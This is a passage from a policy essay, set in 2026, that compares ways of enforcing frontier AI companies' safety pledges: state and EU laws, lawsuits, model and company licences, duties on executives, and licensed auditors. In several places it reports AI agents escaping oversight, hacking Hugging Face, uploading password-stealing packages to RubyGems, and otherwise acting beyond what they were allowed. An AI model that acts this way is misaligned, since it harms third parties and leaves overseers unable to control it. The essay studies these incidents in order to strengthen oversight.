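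If Chinese models are already that close, any American lead must be short. A licence's effect on that lead would depend on what the licence required. Suppose American companies are 13 weeks ahead, and getting a signature delays each release by a week while work on the next model continues. The lead would shrink to 12 weeks and stay there. If the wait also delayed the start of the next model, a company that built four models a year would lose four weeks a year, and its whole lead in a little over three years. A six-month pause would instead put the company three months behind. These figures assume that Chinese developers wouldn't slow down too, but they might if they learn partly from American models.

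The competition argument is therefore strong against a pause by one country, but fairly weak against making an engineer certify tests the company has already promised to run. Some of those tests might even save time, by revealing problems that could otherwise make the company lose weeks shutting down its systems and explaining itself to a foreign government.

A country can also apply its rules to foreign developers. If every frontier model sold in the United States needed a licensed signatory, a Chinese company would have to find one or give up its American customers. Its American rivals would therefore not be at a disadvantage at home. The EU already tries to use access to its market this way, placing duties on AI companies wherever they are based. This works best for a large market, because a developer might leave a small one if complying cost more than it earned there.

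The threat of losing American customers is weaker against developers whose models can be downloaded. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights may have no American customers, even though American companies run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. The law could require those companies to have a licensed engineer test the model and sign the results before offering it. It could do little about a person who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

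## Holding the company, its executives or its auditors to the pledge

An engineer disciplined by a licensing board can take a job abroad. A company that sells AI in California or Europe is easier to penalize, because it has customers and money there. Companies also made most of the safety pledges. Lawmakers could therefore leave engineers unlicensed and instead penalize the company, its executives or the auditors who check its work.

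### Laws that bind companies to their own safety plans

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

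| Law | Status in December 2026 | What can lead to a penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report an incident | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

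For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, and the EU's maximum of $600 million is about 11 days. Suppose that skipping a promised test would let this company release a model a month early, and that the extra month is worth $100 million. California's penalty would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The EU's would deter it if the chance of paying were above one in six. A state might find several violations in one case, though, and bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine.

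Outsiders can easily spot a missing document. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman had called the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September the group said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had run the tests that its documents describe.

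SB 53 is weakest on incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its recommendations for California, that three of the four kinds of incident count only after serious harm occurs. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights, for instance, unless somebody dies or is injured as a result. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the developer judges that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company will often fall outside all four.

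Even when SB 53 requires a report, a "short and plain" description is enough, and California's emergency office cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation. The institute wants developers to report any escape or autonomous cyberattack, whether or not it hurts anyone, and to keep the evidence for five years. Officials could then compel records and testimony. The institute also wants to require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

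California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A year earlier, in a letter to the state, OpenAI (2025) had suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Companies would not have had to prove the same thing twice, but California would have depended on other governments to notice when companies broke their pledges.

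European law also has gaps. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical property, so hacked computers might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

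OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. It has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

It is also uncertain whether the EU's reporting duty covers a model that a company uses only internally. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI explains that Sol's involvement gave the EU a much firmer claim to a report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to tell the AI Office anything.

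### The first lawsuits

The first court cases over escaped AI agents rely mostly on older laws. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. It asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but not for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law. LASST also cites a newer California law, AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own.

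That law removes a defence OpenAI might otherwise have used, but LASST still has to show that it has the right to sue. Hugging Face, the direct victim, has not joined the case. LASST argues that the hack harmed LASST too, because it had to divert staff and money to deal with it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having been a victim. He sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents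 had escaped.

If Bonta wins on that point, a company that publicly described its safeguards and did not maintain them could face penalties for misleading people, even if no law had required the safeguards. Companies could avoid this risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but each company still decides how much its framework promises.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the penalties would total about $400,000. If it counted each of a million users who had relied on misleading assurances, they would total $5 billion.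 Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order requiring it to change its practices. That order could matter more than the money.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office learned about the 80 incidents from OpenAI, which had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Yet the state's power to demand evidence has had limits so far. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bonta complained that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that he had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

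OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether any of Bonta's allegations are true.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One of the four is Public Citizen, the consumer group that ranks medical boards. The non-profits argue that these companies have no realistic plan to prevent their models from causing harm. They quote Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe could cost more than the entire insurance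 industry can cover. If so, no company could pay for the damage, and the threat of having to pay would deter companies less than it should.

Prosecutors could also charge a company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Institute for Law & AI thinks they have a plausible case, but courts would first have to decide whether a company can intend a break-in that its AI agents chose to commit. The institute wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

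### Permission to train or release a model

A government that controls releases can act before the public is exposed. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

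The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount in practice to a licensing system for AI models. It says any developer can see what happened to Anthropic and will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. A company that refuses can lose all its sales of a new model. The government has shown it can impose this penalty within days, while California's medical board takes an average of more than three years over a case that reaches the state's lawyers.

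The administration finished a framework for such releases in August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know what the rule is. The centre worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political or financial reasons. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to allow this only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president.

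Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lends this worry some support. After the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products removed from the department's systems. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, although the majority accepted that the company's intentions might well be "noble". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

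The Pentagon was entitled to buy from another company, and Anthropic did not dispute that. But the wider exclusion punished Anthropic for keeping a safety promise. An agency that licensed models could punish a company in the same way if it answered to a president who disliked the promise. A licensing law would therefore need to forbid officials from making approval conditional on a company abandoning a safety limit.

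Government approval before release would not have covered the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would a signature required only before release. To prevent a similar attack, a model licence would have to cover training and internal testing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to this in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The main bills in Congress would likewise let the government block dangerous models. The Center for American Progress regards two recent ones, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the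 kind of law it wants.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to keep rivals out. Compulsory testing could have that effect. If it cost $20 million per model, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on testing a model, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not the few close to catching up, which the leaders have most reason to fear.

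The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would first delay whoever had the strongest model. If America led China by 13 weeks, as in the earlier example, a single 90-day wait could use up nearly all of that lead if the developer could make no progress on its next model in the meantime. Even if Amodei's motives are partly selfish, so were doctors' when they campaigned for licensing, and some of the laws they won still saved lives.

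A company licence would go further than any of this, because revoking it would stop all of a developer's work on frontier models. For that reason, I doubt a regulator would ever revoke one. If hospitals, banks and government departments relied on the company's models, shutting it down could cause more harm than the breach. Medical boards avoid this problem partly by using lesser penalties, such as probation. A regulator of AI companies would need similar penalties, such as a ban on training larger models until the company had fixed a fault.

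### Duties on the executives

When a company pays a fine, shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who ordered the shortcut may lose nothing. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns ChatGPT, which the Florida Attorney General blames for encouraging suicides and helping mass shooters, so it will not settle who is responsible for an escaped agent.

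In a suit like this, the state usually has to prove what the executive personally did or knew, long after the event. A statute could make that easier. It would require each frontier developer to register the few executives responsible for testing, monitoring and releases. Those executives would have a duty to take reasonable steps to find out about dangers in their area and deal with them. An executive who failed in this duty could lose the right to hold a senior post at any frontier developer.

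This would help with the main difficulty in the Hugging Face case, because leaders with a duty to find out could no longer plead ignorance. A tribunal could also ask the responsible executive to explain OpenAI's reply to the two employees who had warned about poor monitoring, without first tracing a decision through hundreds of engineers.

Executives are also harder to bypass than engineers. A manager whose engineer refuses to sign can look for another engineer, but an executive who gives the order answers only to the board, and any successor would take on the same duty. A fine might matter little to a rich executive, who would probably care much more about losing control of a company they had founded.

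But "reasonable steps" is as vague as "robust controls", and executives might protect themselves by commissioning paperwork or by discouraging staff from putting warnings in writing. The law could reduce this risk by also requiring a few specific acts. For example, the executive might have to answer every written safety warning within a week and personally approve restarting any test that staff had stopped for safety reasons. Failing to do either would be a breach that an investigator could prove from the company's records.

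Foreign developers could still appoint a local figurehead. A government could refuse to accept anyone without authority over the model's development, but it would have to rely on the company's account of who had that authority. It would have no power over executives whose company stayed out of its market.

### Licensing the auditors

The Joint Commitment relies on outside auditors, whom the six signatories are due to hire by the end of December. It does not specify who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might check controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review, and customers could mistake its favourable report for a verdict on the whole system.

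Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she stands to gain if the law requires accredited auditors. She also wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and have outsiders check their work. She describes the skills problem fairly. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls and weigh its evidence, but neither background is enough to judge every part of an AI system.

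Some technical evaluators already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

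This access makes breaches much easier to notice. An evaluator who sees internal test records could check a signed statement about a test within hours, which no watchdog could do from published documents. But these evaluators have access because the companies invited them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid offending the company.

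Licensing would give auditors a reason to report honestly. Only safety audits by licence holders would be legally valid, each audit would have to cover a minimum scope, and a board could revoke the licence of anyone who hid a conflict of interest or signed a report they knew to be false.

The threat of losing its licence would deter an auditor more if it earned more from other clients. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from one AI developer and $45 million from others, all for work that requires the licence. The developer threatens to leave unless the firm ignores a skipped test. Over one year, the firm would gain $5 million by giving in and risk $50 million, so a chance of losing the licence above 10% would be enough to deter it. If the firm earned only $1 million from other clients, it would risk $6 million, and the chance would have to be above 83%. A licensing board could therefore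 limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer, or choose the auditor itself and bill the developer.

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier model, and many of them used to work for the companies or hope to. Strict independence rules might therefore exclude most of those who understand the models, while strict requirements for professional qualifications might exclude groups such as METR and leave the work to established audit firms, much as early medical boards favoured the practitioners who had helped set them up. Joint teams of professional auditors and technical experts would be better than a single required qualification. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, has already joined with AIUC, a certification body, to offer an audit that combines a review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

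Another limit of licensing auditors is that they cannot block anything the developer does. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the committee ignored a serious finding, the auditor would need permission, and preferably a duty, to take it to a regulator that could act.

### Licensing an AI system as a clinician

A few proposals would license the AI system itself. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has cleared it.

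Revoking such a licence could protect patients quickly, because it would take every copy of the system out of use at once. The threat of revocation would deter only the company that sells the system, since the system itself has no income or career to lose. The licence would therefore be a model licence for one kind of work. Patients would also need to know whether to sue the developer or the clinic if the system prescribed the wrong drug. And because the licence would cover only treatment, it would do nothing to enforce a developer's promise to test whether a general-purpose model can help people make biological weapons.

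### How the options compare

The table rates each option on the five conditions for enforcement. The ratings are judgements, and for options that do not exist yet, they assume the better-designed versions described above. The rating for licensed engineers assumes that they must sign a statement about each safety test. Enforcement depends on the conditions in combination, so one "weak" rating can make an option ineffective even if it rates well on the others.

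| Option | Clear rule | Someone notices a breach | Power to act | Severe sanction | Hard to escape by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Fair: the company writes its own plan | Weak: mostly self-reporting | Fair: the state can sue, but cannot order a technical inquiry under SB 53 | Weak: minutes of revenue | Fair: tied to a large market |
| EU AI Act | Fair: "serious incident" is unclear | Weak: mostly self-reporting | Strong: the Commission can fine | Strong: up to 3% of turnover | Fair: internal models may fall outside |
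| Lawsuits under older laws | Weak: courts decide afterwards | Fair: usually only after harm | Strong: courts can issue orders | Uncertain: depends on how courts count violations | Fair: needs a link to the state |
| Model licence | Strong, if the tests are public | Strong for releases, weak for internal models | Strong: no approval, no release | Strong: lost sales | Fair: weaker for downloadable models |
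| Company licence | Fair: many conditions to interpret | Fair: needs inspectors | Strong on paper | Strong, but a regulator may not dare to use it | Fair: the company could leave the market |
| Executive duties | Fair: strong for listed acts | Fair: warnings leave records | Strong over registered executives | Strong: loss of control of the company | Fair: risk of figureheads abroad |
| Licensed auditors | Strong, if the law sets the scope | Strong, with full access to records | Weak over the developer, strong over the auditor | Strong for firms with many clients | Strong, if only licensed audits count |
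| Licensed engineers | Strong for a signed test statement | Weak without an auditor | Fair: reaches the signatory, not the manager | Fair: other software work remains | Weak: many can work elsewhere |
| Licensed clinical AI | Fair: can borrow medical standards | Fair: patients and records exist | Strong: every copy stops | Fair: falls only on the seller | Fair: tied to the place of treatment |
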